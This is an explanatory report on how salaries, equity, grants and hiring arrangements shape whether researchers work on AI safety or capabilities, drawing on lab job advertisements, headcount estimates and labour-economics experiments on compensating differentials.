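# How Employment and Funding Structures Steer Researchers Between AI Safety and Capabilities Work

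## The jobs a safety-minded researcher can take and who pays for them

The main aim of AI safety research is to make AI systems less dangerous or easier to oversee, while the main aim of capabilities research is to make them able to do more. Both need people who can train large models, run experiments on them and interpret the results, so they compete for much the same staff. The companies that train the most capable models, usually called frontier labs, hire for both. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nonprofits, universities and government institutes also employ safety researchers, and charitable funds pay some people directly.

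Researchers who worry about AI risk can act on that worry in several ways, which differ greatly in pay, security and how easy they are to leave. Salaries, company stock, grants, health insurance and visas all affect the choice, but few people have measured how strongly they do so among AI safety researchers. Most of the measurements come from labour economists who studied other workers, and it takes judgement to decide how well each result applies to AI safety researchers.

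### Work that counts as both

Both definitions classify work by its purpose, which is a poor guide to its effect. Training from human feedback is the standard example. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the first model then trains to produce answers that the second one scores highly. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey with data up to 2024, lists this method among OpenAI's contributions to safety, and the method helps models follow their users' intentions. It also turned raw text predictors into assistants that people would pay for, and the revenue helps fund larger models. Someone who improves the method therefore contributes to both safety and capabilities, whatever their team is called.

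Scalable oversight, meaning techniques for supervising a model on tasks that its supervisors cannot easily check, can also serve both safety and capabilities. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for safety research on this and related topics. But if such a technique works, a lab can also use it to train models on hard tasks whose answers it previously could not grade reliably. Research on robustness, meaning how well a system performs in conditions it never met in training, appeals to safety funders and to companies selling AI agents for different reasons.

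Other jobs are clearly capabilities research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, reviewed the labs' hiring pages in March 2026 and found Anthropic recruiting people to build practice environments in which models learn new capabilities. But much work falls between safety and capabilities and is hard to sort mechanically. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses titles to classify publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as safety, capabilities or other, yet a paper on human feedback could reasonably count as either safety or capabilities. Job titles have the same weakness, since they show what an employer calls the work but not what the work does once the lab uses it.

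### Six arrangements

| Arrangement | Employer | Source of the money | Usual length | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal grant | None | A charitable fund | Months to about a year | The money runs out and no fund renews it |
| Fellowship or residency | Often none; the programme pays a stipend | Donors, or a frontier lab | Weeks to months; years for doctoral fellowships | A fixed end date |
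| Nonprofit job | The nonprofit | Donors, mostly through grants | Open-ended while funds last | Resignation, dismissal, lost funding, a change of strategy |
| University or government institute | The university or the state | Research councils, donors, taxpayers | Often a fixed term of a few years | End of contract, a budget cut, closure of the centre |
| Lab safety team | A frontier lab | Investors and customers | Open-ended | Resignation, dismissal, reorganisation |
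| Capabilities job | A frontier lab | Investors and customers | Open-ended | Resignation, dismissal, reorganisation |

Personal grants are small. The Long-Term Future Fund supports individuals who are retraining, changing careers or doing independent research, and its median AI safety grant was $25,000, according to the *Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. That covers five months of work for someone who needs $5,000 a month, and they will spend part of the fifth month applying for the next grant.

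Fellowships offer more structure. Participants typically join a cohort, work under a mentor and receive a stipend or have their costs covered. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programmes that take people from outside the usual academic and lab pipelines, and several of them recruit career-changers. Most run once or twice a year with short application windows, and many of the cohorts for the coming winter had closed by October 2026. A person who misses a window may have to wait half a year, which is a problem for someone who has already resigned from another job. Labs also run such programmes, including Anthropic's residency, a paid research placement for established technical leaders lasting six weeks to six months.

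Nonprofits that employ safety researchers usually depend on grants themselves. The median AI safety grant from Open Philanthropy, long the field's largest funder, was about $257,000. The *Overview* uses a rule of thumb that an employee costs an organisation about twice their gross salary once taxes, benefits, office space and computing are included. By that rule, the median grant pays for roughly one researcher on $130,000 for one year. Many grants are much bigger (the Center for AI Safety received $4 million of general support in 2023), so the median is a better guide to the size of a typical grant than to an organisation's budget. A nonprofit job can also end because the organisation changes direction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, wound down its technical research in 2024 and turned to advocacy.

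Outside funders may pay the salaries of university researchers. The *Overview* says with fair confidence that philanthropic funders paid for most academic AI safety groups. One example it gives is Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which received $11 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021 to cover five years. A researcher who leaves a nonprofit for such a group may gain a longer contract but still depend on the same donor. Doctoral students with government funding are more independent of such donors. The UK's research funding agency, for example, pays for AI studentships that typically last four years. Taxes fund government institutes, which depend on political support. The UK's AI Security Institute is the largest employer among them.

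The last two rows of the table are nearly identical because safety and capabilities researchers at the same frontier lab have the same employer, the same kind of stock and usually the same benefits. Moving between the two teams can cost a researcher little or no money, but moving from either team to a nonprofit changes nearly everything about how they are paid.

### Salary, stock and runway

On top of salary, frontier labs pay researchers equity, which is company stock or a right to receive it. Nonprofits, universities and governments can't do this because they have no stock. Total compensation is salary, bonus and the yearly value of any equity.

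Employees come to own their equity in stages, a process called vesting. American technology companies commonly spread vesting over four years with a one-year cliff, meaning that nothing vests before the first anniversary. A researcher with a $400,000 grant on those terms would get nothing by leaving after eleven months but keep $100,000 by leaving after twelve. Each further month adds a little over $8,000.

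When a company lists on a stock exchange, a lock-up usually stops staff from selling even their vested stock for a time. After Anthropic listed in November 2026, current and former employees and other insiders, except the founders, could sell some shares on the first day of trading, up to 10% of the group's locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), which cites the filing. More shares become available for sale on four dates between mid-December and early February, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and the rest follow in steps after the company's earnings reports over the next year. The value of the shares can change while staff wait to sell. Anthropic's opened at $111.50 and stood at $88.30 two days later. Staff who resign forfeit their unvested stock, but they normally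 keep vested stock under lock-up and only have to wait to sell it.

Runway is how long a person or organisation can keep going on the money they already have. A nonprofit that has $1.2 million and spends $100,000 a month has a year of runway, as does a researcher who has $60,000 in savings and spends $5,000 a month.

### How many people do each kind of work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) has the most detailed headcount. It estimates that technical safety research has about 600 full-time equivalents and non-technical work, such as policy, governance and advocacy, has about 500. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The author got the new figures by listing the organisations in the field, looking at each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and published work, and then making what the author called "an intuitive guess".

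By this count, the labs employ only about 15% of the field: 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The UK's AI Security Institute alone has 50. The number of researchers outside the labs is somewhat too high, because it includes the staff of organisations that mainly train or host other people.

Readers of the analysis thought its lab numbers were too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another noticed that the new dataset had raised the figures for earlier years and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100%. The author partly answered this by explaining that the new model assumes every organisation has had its present staff since its founding, which inflates the early figures but doesn't imply anything about 2025. The author also conceded that the lab count covers only teams that work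 on safety full time and misses staff who do so occasionally.

A much larger figure for the labs appeared in March 2026. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of safety staffing and found it tiny beside the effort going into more powerful systems. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short digest of the column, reports her estimate as about 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Around 200 of them were at OpenAI, where the earlier analysis had found 15. The two counts were made about a year apart or less, so hiring is unlikely to explain the thirteenfold gap. The gap probably comes from different definitions, since the lower count includes only dedicated technical teams and the higher one, as Mentat points out, leaves "safety" undefined. Anywhere from 90 to 370 people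 is defensible for the labs, depending on the definition.

Nobody seems to have published a direct count of capabilities researchers. Total staff is a poor substitute because most employees of an AI company do other work, and the totals are hard to compare. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles them, notes that OpenAI's figure includes many support staff whose counterparts at Google may not be counted as Google DeepMind staff. In a study of job advertisements, Denain and Hutcheson found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, compared with 31% and 28% for sales and related work. Applying the research shares to 11,000 staff would give between 770 and 1,320 researchers of all kinds. The true number is probably higher, because companies that are building up a sales force advertise for salespeople, so open roles understate the research staff already in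 place, and because many engineers outside "research" also make models more capable. The estimate is also uncertain because one listing can lead to ten hires or none.

Capabilities researchers very likely outnumber safety researchers inside the labs, though no one can say precisely by how much. The gap may be widening. The *Field Growth Analysis* reports that technical safety staff grew by about 21% a year. One commenter guessed from a chart that the capabilities field grew by 30 to 40%, but that estimate deserves little weight.

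### Entering, choosing and leaving

Money can affect a researcher at three separate points, and a finding about one of them is weak evidence about the others.

Many students and people with careers elsewhere who consider entering the field have no safety job to compare with what they do now, so they mainly need to know whether they can pay the rent while they retrain. A small grant can matter a lot to them, but a lab's stock plan hardly matters unless the lab is likely to hire them. The effect of funding on entry is hard to study because headcounts and other datasets of the field leave out people who never entered it, such as someone who considered a five-month grant but stayed in a software job.

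Only people with more than one realistic offer can choose their employer. Economists call the pay a worker gives up for a job they like better, or demands for one they like less, a compensating differential. Sometimes the choice is between two companies that both pay in salary and equity, rather than between a rich lab and a poor nonprofit. Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and complained as he left that OpenAI put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025). A move like his is some evidence of what he thought of the two labs, but very little evidence of how much pay he would have given up to leave the industry.

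Unvested stock, lock-ups and savings matter when researchers already in a job decide whether to stay or leave. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the widely noticed resignation of Jacob Coxon, who announced in September 2026 that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Public resignations show that some people leave, but not how many colleagues with the same fears stayed or whether they stayed because of money. Wealthy employees may still feel that leaving is unsafe. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios for *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) that clients with a great deal of equity often ask what would happen if their luck changed. Her clients are technology workers in general, and people who hire a financial adviser may worry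 more than most, so her remark is at most weak evidence about safety researchers.

Google DeepMind has clauses that bar some of its AI researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, according to Fortune. On its face, such a clause delays a move to another lab's safety team, the option with the smallest pay cut, but not a move to a university or nonprofit.

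## Salary differences between safety and capabilities jobs

Frontier labs pay far more than most nonprofits and universities, largely because they offer stock on top of salary. Within a single lab, safety and capabilities staff get similar salary offers. Pay therefore gives researchers a strong reason to join a lab but little reason to choose capabilities work once there, though these comparisons don't show whether researchers choose jobs based on pay.

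### Safety and capabilities staff in the same lab

The salary ranges in labs' job advertisements show no consistent difference between safety staff and their colleagues. These ranges are the best public evidence on whether safety staff earn less.

OpenAI advertises some safety and capabilities jobs with the same pay band. It offers $380,000 to $500,000 both for its *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* job and for a research engineer job on Codex, its coding agent. It offers $295,000 to $445,000 both for misalignment research and for its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* job, which is with the team behind its reasoning models.

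Where the salary bands differ, capabilities jobs usually pay more. OpenAI's *Researcher, Training*, a job designing new architectures for the company's main models, has the highest maximum, with a band of $300,000 to $600,000. An OpenAI job in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product, pays $295,000 to $555,000. Among safety jobs, OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* pays $295,000 to $500,000, and an OpenAI job in alignment science pays $250,000 to $445,000. Across these eight advertisements, the midpoints average about $389,000 for safety and $421,000 for capabilities, a difference of 8%. The comparison includes only four jobs on each side and doesn't control for seniority, so a difference that small could easily depend on which jobs happened to be open.

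At Anthropic, the salary gap between safety and capabilities jobs depends on which teams one compares. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* has a band of $350,000 to $500,000. *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* (2026) has the same band, although that team works on the models' alignment and safety as well as their capabilities. *Research Engineer, Pretraining*, which is clearly capabilities research, has a band of $350,000 to $850,000. The top of that band is $350,000 higher than for alignment science, but Anthropic posts the same band for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which most people count as safety research.

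One capabilities job at Anthropic, *Research Engineer, Universes*, has a higher minimum salary. It pays $500,000 to $850,000 and is on a team that builds practice environments for AI agents. Anthropic wants applicants with good research taste or senior technical experience, so the higher minimum may reflect seniority more than the kind of work.

Anthropic's salary bands have also changed a lot. An older version of its alignment science advertisement listed $315,000 to $340,000. An older version of *Research Engineer, Pre-training* listed $340,000 to $425,000, at a time when Anthropic offered interpretability researchers up to $560,000. The ceiling for that safety team was therefore $135,000 higher than for the pretraining team. The pretraining ceiling has since doubled, and the interpretability and pretraining ceilings are now equal. Such comparisons may not hold a year later, and none of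 these advertisements is good evidence of a lasting premium for capabilities work.

*Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* lists a US salary of $174,000 to $253,000, plus a 15% target bonus and stock. *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) lists the same salary. On the capabilities side, Google DeepMind offers a senior research scientist in Canada C$185,000 to C$191,000, also with a 15% target bonus and stock. Pay in the two countries differs too much for these listings to show whether Google DeepMind pays safety and capabilities researchers differently.

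The choice of lab seems to matter more for salary than the choice of team. The highest salary in Google DeepMind's ordinary safety band is $42,000 below the lowest in OpenAI's alignment band. A full 15% bonus would raise the Google DeepMind salary to about $291,000, still below OpenAI's minimum. Google DeepMind offers more for senior roles, with *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* listed at $262,000 to $365,000 and a 25% bonus target.

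All three labs add stock to these salaries, but none of the advertisements gives the amount. An older posting, Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, called equity "a major component of the total compensation". Two researchers with the same salary could receive very different stock grants, so capabilities jobs could pay more than safety jobs even when the salaries match.

Any such premium may be modest for ordinary staff, because the teams recruit from the same pool. OpenAI says applicants for the agent safety job need no safety experience, and it welcomes people who have worked in other areas. A company that hopes to attract capable engineers from elsewhere in AI can't pay them much less for choosing safety. This is inferred from how labs recruit, though, and only data on stock grants by team could confirm it.

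### Pay at nonprofits

US nonprofits must report the pay of their officers and best-paid staff on their tax returns. When MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reviewed its own salaries, it used these returns to compare pay at AI safety and effective altruism organisations from 2019 to 2023. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, and many of its members fund or work on AI safety.) The most common level of pay in 2023 was about $178,000. This figure describes better-paid staff, because the returns omit many employees who earned less than $100,000. The omission seemed to have little effect on the medians.

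The review also found that organisations of similar size paid differently for equivalent roles, for example Redwood Research and FAR.AI, two nonprofits that do technical safety research. Differences in funding probably explain this, but that was a guess, and uneven pay policies could also have contributed.

Current advertisements show an even wider spread. FAR.AI offered $170,000 to $270,000 for a research lead in May 2026, and its undated *Research Scientist* posting lists $100,000 to $175,000. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, lists $250,000 to $500,000 in its *Research Scientist/Research Engineer* posting. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests whether frontier models pose a threat, offers technical staff a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116 and is open to paying exceptional researchers much more.

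METR describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs" in its *Careers*. The midpoint of its salary band is about $394,000, close to the $397,500 midpoint for OpenAI's alignment job. METR raised its pay to reach this level, having earlier offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. A researcher can therefore no longer assume that nonprofit work means a low salary, though at many organisations it still does.

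Resolution, a new organisation that uses AI to speed up alignment research, has gone further. It lives on a large grant and has published a pay scale for research engineers, which appears in Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer*:

| Level | In person | Remote | Remote pay as a share of in-person pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3, software engineer I | $236,000 | $141,000 | 60% |
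| L4, software engineer II | $346,000 | $208,000 | 60% |
| L5, senior | $451,000 | $270,000 | 60% |
| L6, staff | $670,000 | $402,000 | 60% |
| L7, senior staff | $930,000 | $738,000 | 79% |

Resolution's offices are in Berkeley and London, and it considers remote work only in exceptional cases. Someone who can't move to either city would give up $95,000 a year at the lowest level and $268,000 at L6. The $930,000 top salary is higher than the top of any lab band above, but few people are likely to qualify for it, and a lab would normally also pay someone that senior a lot of stock. Resolution describes its pay as well above nonprofit and academic norms but acknowledges that "we won't match frontier-lab equity".

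### What researchers gain by leaving universities

The best evidence on the pay of university researchers who move to companies comes from a study summarised by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. The study linked academic publication records to US Census Bureau data on employers and employees to follow the jobs, earnings and output of 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

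Researchers who left academia permanently saw their earnings rise by 63% relative to similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. Comparing them with other job changers is sensible because people often get a raise when they change employers, whatever the sector. But this comparison doesn't remove the selection effect. Academics with unusually good offers are the most likely to accept them, so a typical professor who moved might gain less than 63%.

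The pay gap between industry and universities grew fastest among the best paid. In 2015 dollars, earnings at the top 1% level rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. Top industry pay therefore went from about twice top university pay to about five times. Average academic salaries fell over the same period after inflation.

Women probably gained less than men by moving from academia to industry. Their average earnings were 83% of men's in academia but 72% in industry, although differences in seniority or specialism could explain some of the difference.

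These figures cover AI researchers in general, few of whom would have been doing safety research. The rise in departures came mainly from young researchers joining firms with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years of history, and OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to qualify. The employment figures also stop before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and competition for researchers intensified. The 63% figure is good evidence that AI researchers earn more in industry, but it probably understates how much more they can now earn by moving to a frontier lab.

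Researchers who left also published 65% fewer papers a year and filed far more patents. Someone who wants every lab to be able to use their safety research could see this as a drawback of leaving that the earnings figures don't reflect. The drawback may be smaller on a lab safety team that publishes freely than in the industrial jobs most of these researchers took.

### Why a few researchers earn so much

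Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough yearly pay estimates of $50,000 for a postdoc, $1 million for a typical frontier lab researcher and more than $30 million for a star. The postdoc figure comes from US National Science Foundation data. The lab figure covers mid-level researchers at OpenAI and comes from Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay data from employees. The figure for stars comes only from news reports.

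Epoch AI argues that a thirtyfold pay gap between a star and an ordinary colleague can result from much smaller differences in ability, through what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. The effect requires that one person's work can reach a very large market and that a larger number of slightly weaker workers is a poor substitute for the best one. Actors meet both conditions better than truck drivers do, and an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times the median for the occupation, compared with 1.4 times for a truck driver.

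AI research fits this pattern because one improvement to a model can reach everyone who uses it. Hiring more people is a poor substitute for hiring the best researcher because labs have limited computing power for experiments. Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run only ten large experiments. A star researcher learns something useful from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. A second very good researcher doesn't help much, because they are likely to learn the same two things. The star's small advantage is then worth a lot of money to a company with a vast number of users.

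Competition between labs raises salaries further. If a company believes that winning the race will be enormously profitable, it will pay heavily for a slightly better chance of winning. Epoch AI offers this as an explanation for the $100 million packages that Meta allegedly offered to recruit top researchers from OpenAI. A package may cover more than one year, and $100 million over four years would be $25 million a year.

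Epoch AI admits that other causes contribute to the pay gap. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, and many manage teams. Nobody has a good measure of researcher quality, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from ability and how much from the superstar effect. The superstar explanation is plausible, but it hasn't been tested on data about researchers.

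If this is right, the highest pay should go mostly to capabilities researchers. A method that makes a model more useful brings in revenue from all its customers, whereas few customers would pay extra for a better test of whether the model deceives its developers. Meta's reported offers fit this pattern, since the company was recruiting for its superintelligence project. Among the most sought-after people at the labs, capabilities pay may therefore far exceed safety pay, and job advertisements would not show this gap. However, very few safety researchers would receive an offer like Meta's.

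The superstar effect also has a small upside for nonprofits. If small differences in ability explain large differences in pay, a nonprofit that can't afford a star may be able to hire someone nearly as good for a small fraction of the salary.

### The gap with and without stock

The table below lists pay from 2025 and 2026, along with undated advertisements and older figures for universities and nonprofits. Not all rows are comparable, because some cover only salary and others include stock.

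| Job | Yearly pay | What it covers | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoc | About $50,000 | Salary | Epoch AI estimate from official data |
| Top 1% of university AI researchers | $392,000 in 2015 dollars | Earnings | Census records, older than most other rows |
| Better-paid staff at safety and effective altruism nonprofits | About $178,000 | Reported pay | Tax returns for 2023 |
| FAR.AI research lead | $170,000–$270,000 | Salary | Job listing, May 2026 |
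| Transluce researcher | $250,000–$500,000 | Salary | Reposted advertisement, undated |
| METR technical staff | $285,548–$503,116 | Base salary | Employer's advertisement, 2026 |
| Resolution research engineer, in person | $236,000–$930,000 | Salary | Job listing, 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, safety | $174,000–$253,000 | Salary before bonus and stock | Reposted advertisement, June 2026 |
| OpenAI, four safety jobs | $250,000–$500,000 | Salary before bonus and stock | Employer's advertisements |
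| OpenAI, four capabilities jobs | $295,000–$600,000 | Salary before bonus and stock | Employer's advertisements |
| Anthropic, two safety jobs | $350,000–$850,000 | Salary before stock | Employer's and reposted advertisements |
| Anthropic, three capabilities jobs | $350,000–$850,000 | Salary before stock | Employer's and reposted advertisements |
| Mid-level OpenAI researcher | About $1 million | Total compensation | Epoch AI estimate from employee reports |
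| Star researcher | Over $30 million | Total compensation | Epoch AI estimate from news reports |
| Meta's alleged offers | $100 million | Whole package | Allegation |

A nonprofit-style job at Resolution can be compared reasonably fairly with a lab job at OpenAI. Epoch AI's $1 million estimate is for OpenAI's levels 4 and 5, and Resolution's L4 and L5 jobs pay $346,000 and $451,000 in person, though the levels may not match exactly. The midpoint of OpenAI's alignment salary band, $397,500, is a reasonable proxy for its salary without stock.

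The gap in salary alone averages close to zero. Resolution's L4 pays $51,500 less than the OpenAI midpoint, and its L5 pays $53,500 more. With stock and bonuses included, L4 pays $654,000 a year less and L5 pays $549,000 less, an average gap of about $600,000. A researcher at Resolution earns about 60% less in total.

Remote staff at Resolution do worse on both measures. Salaries for its L4 and L5 staff are $189,500 and $127,500 below the OpenAI midpoint, and the gaps in total compensation are $792,000 and $730,000. For FAR.AI's research lead, whose salary band has a midpoint of $220,000, the gaps are $177,500 in salary and $780,000 in total compensation, though a research lead may be more senior than the OpenAI staff in this comparison.

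The $1 million estimate is the least reliable number here. It relies on what employees chose to report, it covers OpenAI researchers in general rather than the safety team, and much of the pay is stock of uncertain value. But even if everything OpenAI pays on top of salary were worth half as much, its researcher would still receive about $300,000 a year more than the one at Resolution.

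## How far pay changes what researchers choose

Some researchers would choose a lab over a nonprofit even at equal pay because the lab has more computing power, and others would stay at the nonprofit whatever the lab offered. Pay changes the choice only for those who would prefer the nonprofit at equal pay but would join the lab for more money. Their number depends on how much researchers value one kind of work over another, so a pay gap of several hundred thousand dollars doesn't show how many would switch if it closed.

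### When someone takes the lower-paid job

The theory of compensating differentials treats that value as a sum of money. Suppose a lab offers a researcher a yearly income of L, and a nonprofit offers a lower income of N. Let v be the largest yearly pay cut the researcher would accept to do the nonprofit's work instead of the lab's. They take the nonprofit job if

v > L − N

The term v covers everything about the two jobs except pay, including how interesting the work is, who the colleagues are and how much good the researcher thinks each job does. v can be negative, for example if the researcher thinks safety work goes better with a lab's computers.

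A researcher willing to give up at most $80,000 in pay to work at the nonprofit will take the job there if the lab pays $50,000 more, but not if the lab pays $500,000 more. In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers whose limits are spread evenly between zero and $200,000, 75 choose the nonprofit when the pay gap is $50,000, 25 when it is $150,000, and none when it is $500,000. Their preferences stay the same throughout, but at the largest gap researchers who care a great deal about the nonprofit's work make the same choice as those who don't care at all.

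In reality, some people have a v far above $200,000, especially if they believe human survival is at stake. The nonprofit would still hire some of them at a pay gap of $500,000, but they would be unusual, and narrowing the gap to $450,000 would probably attract few others. The same $50,000 reduction would matter much more if the gap were already small.

This also explains why a lab's safety team can attract people whom a nonprofit can't. Safety and capabilities jobs at the same lab pay similar salaries. If stock grants are similar too, a researcher who mildly prefers safety will choose the lab's safety team over its capabilities team, but will turn down a nonprofit that pays $600,000 less. Working on capabilities at a lab is therefore better evidence of what a researcher prefers to work on than not working at a nonprofit.

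### Comparing offers to the same person

It is hard to measure how much pay researchers will give up to be able to publish by comparing the salaries of different people, because the most able often get both better pay and better working conditions. Suppose a strong biologist is offered $90,000 by a company that lets scientists publish and $100,000 by one that doesn't. A weaker biologist is offered $70,000 and $80,000 for the same two kinds of job. Each would give up $10,000 by choosing to publish. But if the strong biologist takes the job that allows publishing and the weaker one takes the higher salary, a survey will show the publishing scientist earning $90,000 and the other earning $80,000, as if employers paid extra to people who publish.

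Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by collecting the job offers that biologists received at the end of their first postdoc. Offers to the same person differ in the job but not in the person's ability. The main sample had 164 offers to 66 biologists, according to MIT lecture slides that cover the study (Williams 2015, *Scientific workforce*). Stern recorded each offer's salary, whether the employer allowed publishing, how strongly it encouraged it, and whether the biologist could continue their postdoctoral research.

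When Stern compared job offers made to the same person, the more scientific jobs paid less. Comparisons between different people had misleadingly suggested the opposite. The more scientific jobs still paid less when Stern excluded academic offers, which matters because universities differ from companies in many other ways.

The lower salaries may understate how much the biologists valued open science. In Stern's model, a company that takes part in science may also become more productive and share some of the gain with its researchers. If publishing is worth $15,000 to a scientist and the company gives the scientist $5,000 of the extra profit, the salary will be only $10,000 lower.

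The sample was small, and the method assumes that employers meant all their offers equally seriously. Stern checked this assumption by comparing accepted and rejected offers, which were similar. The study is good evidence that trained researchers will give up some pay for work they prefer, and this is probably true of AI safety researchers too. It is much weaker evidence about how much AI safety researchers would give up, because Stern compared baseline salaries, while most of the pay gap between labs and nonprofits comes from stock.

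### How much tastes differ

Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed more than 400 science and engineering PhD students about their "taste for science", meaning their desire for independence, publishing, peer recognition and basic research. Students who preferred a career in industry had less of this taste and cared more about salary. Industrial and academic researchers therefore differ before they start work, which is a selection effect. A survey finding that lab employees care more about money than nonprofit employees do would not show that working at a lab had changed them.

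Sauermann and Roach later measured one part of this taste, the wish to publish. For *The Price of Silence*, they asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at companies that differed only in how much they let scientists publish. The answers varied widely, and some scientists seemed to see publishing as a burden. More able scientists wanted more money to give up publishing, because they cared more about it. A company can therefore keep its results secret cheaply by hiring scientists who don't mind, but those scientists may be less able.

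Frontier labs are in a similar position when they hire for capabilities research. They don't have to pay extra to attract people who worry about AI risk if they can fill the jobs with people who don't. They could lose talent this way if the best researchers worry more than others, but the survey doesn't show whether they do. Its respondents were also considering hypothetical jobs, and they might ask for different pay if they had a real offer.

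The reason for a preference affects how long it lasts. Sauermann and Roach point out that scientists who accept less pay in order to publish may be investing in their careers, and may therefore ask for more money later or leave. A young researcher might take a nonprofit safety job for the same reason, to build the record they need to get into a lab.

Career preferences also change during training. In another survey by Roach and Sauermann, of 854 PhD students at 39 American universities, 80% were interested in an academic research career in 2010 and only 55% still were three years later, according to BioTechniques' *The real reasons PhDs are leaving academia*. Roach and Sauermann asked the students to ignore the job market, so a shortage of posts shouldn't explain the fall. Students' enthusiasm for safety research may predict just as poorly what they will want when they get their first lab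 offer.

### Whether higher pay attracts less committed people

If nonprofits raised their salaries, more people would apply, but the new applicants might care less about the work. Three field experiments tested this with public-service jobs in Mexico, Zambia and Uganda. The workers were not researchers, and most were poor by the standards of AI companies. But the economists randomly varied what the job advertisements promised, so the advertisements caused any systematic difference between the groups of applicants.

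Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a Mexican government programme hiring 350 community development agents for poor and often violent areas. The programme advertised a monthly wage of 5,000 pesos (about $500) at 65 recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at 41 others. The details come from *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. Applicants at the high-wage sites had earned 22% more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of motivation for public service. The motivation difference is small, roughly the distance between the 50th and 54th percentiles, but critics of high pay would expect the high-wage applicants to score lower.

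The higher wage also raised the job offer acceptance rate from 43% to 58%. Higher pay made up for unattractive locations, as the theory of compensating differentials predicts. Each additional 10 kilometres from home reduced acceptance by 2.7 percentage points at the low wage and had almost no effect at the high one. The study did not track how well the new agents worked.

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Zambia that did follow recruits. The researchers worked with the government as it recruited for a new community health job in 48 districts. Posters in half of the districts emphasised the chance of a career as a nurse or clinical officer, while those in the other half emphasised serving the community. None of the posters mentioned pay, so the experiment tested the effect of career prospects, not salary.

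The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results. These applicants were slightly less committed to the community on average, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Commitment did not differ among the best-qualified applicants, from whom the hiring panels mostly chose. Everyone hired then trained together for a year and learned the same things about promotion, so any later difference in their work had to come from who had applied. Health workers recruited with the career posters made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower.

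Ashraf and colleagues explain this with a model in which talented people have better alternatives. Someone who could earn more elsewhere will apply only if they care a lot about the work, so the most able applicants are also the most committed. Better prospects in the job attract even more able people, who must also care a lot to turn down their alternatives. Among less able applicants, who give up little by applying, better prospects can attract people who care less.

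In Uganda, advertising higher earnings drove committed people away. *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) studied how BRAC, a large development charity, recruited village health promoters. The promoters gave health advice and checked on pregnant women and new mothers. They received no salary but earned money by selling soap, salt and other goods. Deserranno randomly assigned 315 villages to one of three true statements about monthly earnings: that promoters made up to 200,000 shillings, 30,000 on average, or at least 7,000. The statements did not change actual earnings, which depended on sales.

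The BRAC summary of *Financial Incentives as Signals* reports that advertising higher earnings for health promoters attracted 36% more applicants. An earlier version of the study, in Deserranno's *Essays in Development Economics* (2015), shows that it also changed who applied. Women who had never volunteered in health were three times as likely to apply at the highest advertised figure as at the lowest, while those who had volunteered were 36% less likely. When the new promoters could give money privately to a health charity, those recruited with the highest figure gave 55% less. They were also 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. Some may have quit because they earned less than they had hoped, but differences in commitment accounted for about 40% of the increase in quitting.

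### Why the experiments disagree

Deserranno argues that Ugandan applicants used the pay to judge what the job was like, because BRAC was new to their villages and nobody there had done this work before. In a separate experiment with 6,844 women, those who saw the highest earnings figure were 17% more likely than those who saw the lowest to think that promoters did the job for money rather than to improve health. They also expected promoters to spend more of their time selling. Mexican and Zambian applicants already knew their governments as employers, and the jobs didn't involve selling, so better terms gave them little reason to doubt the purpose of the work.

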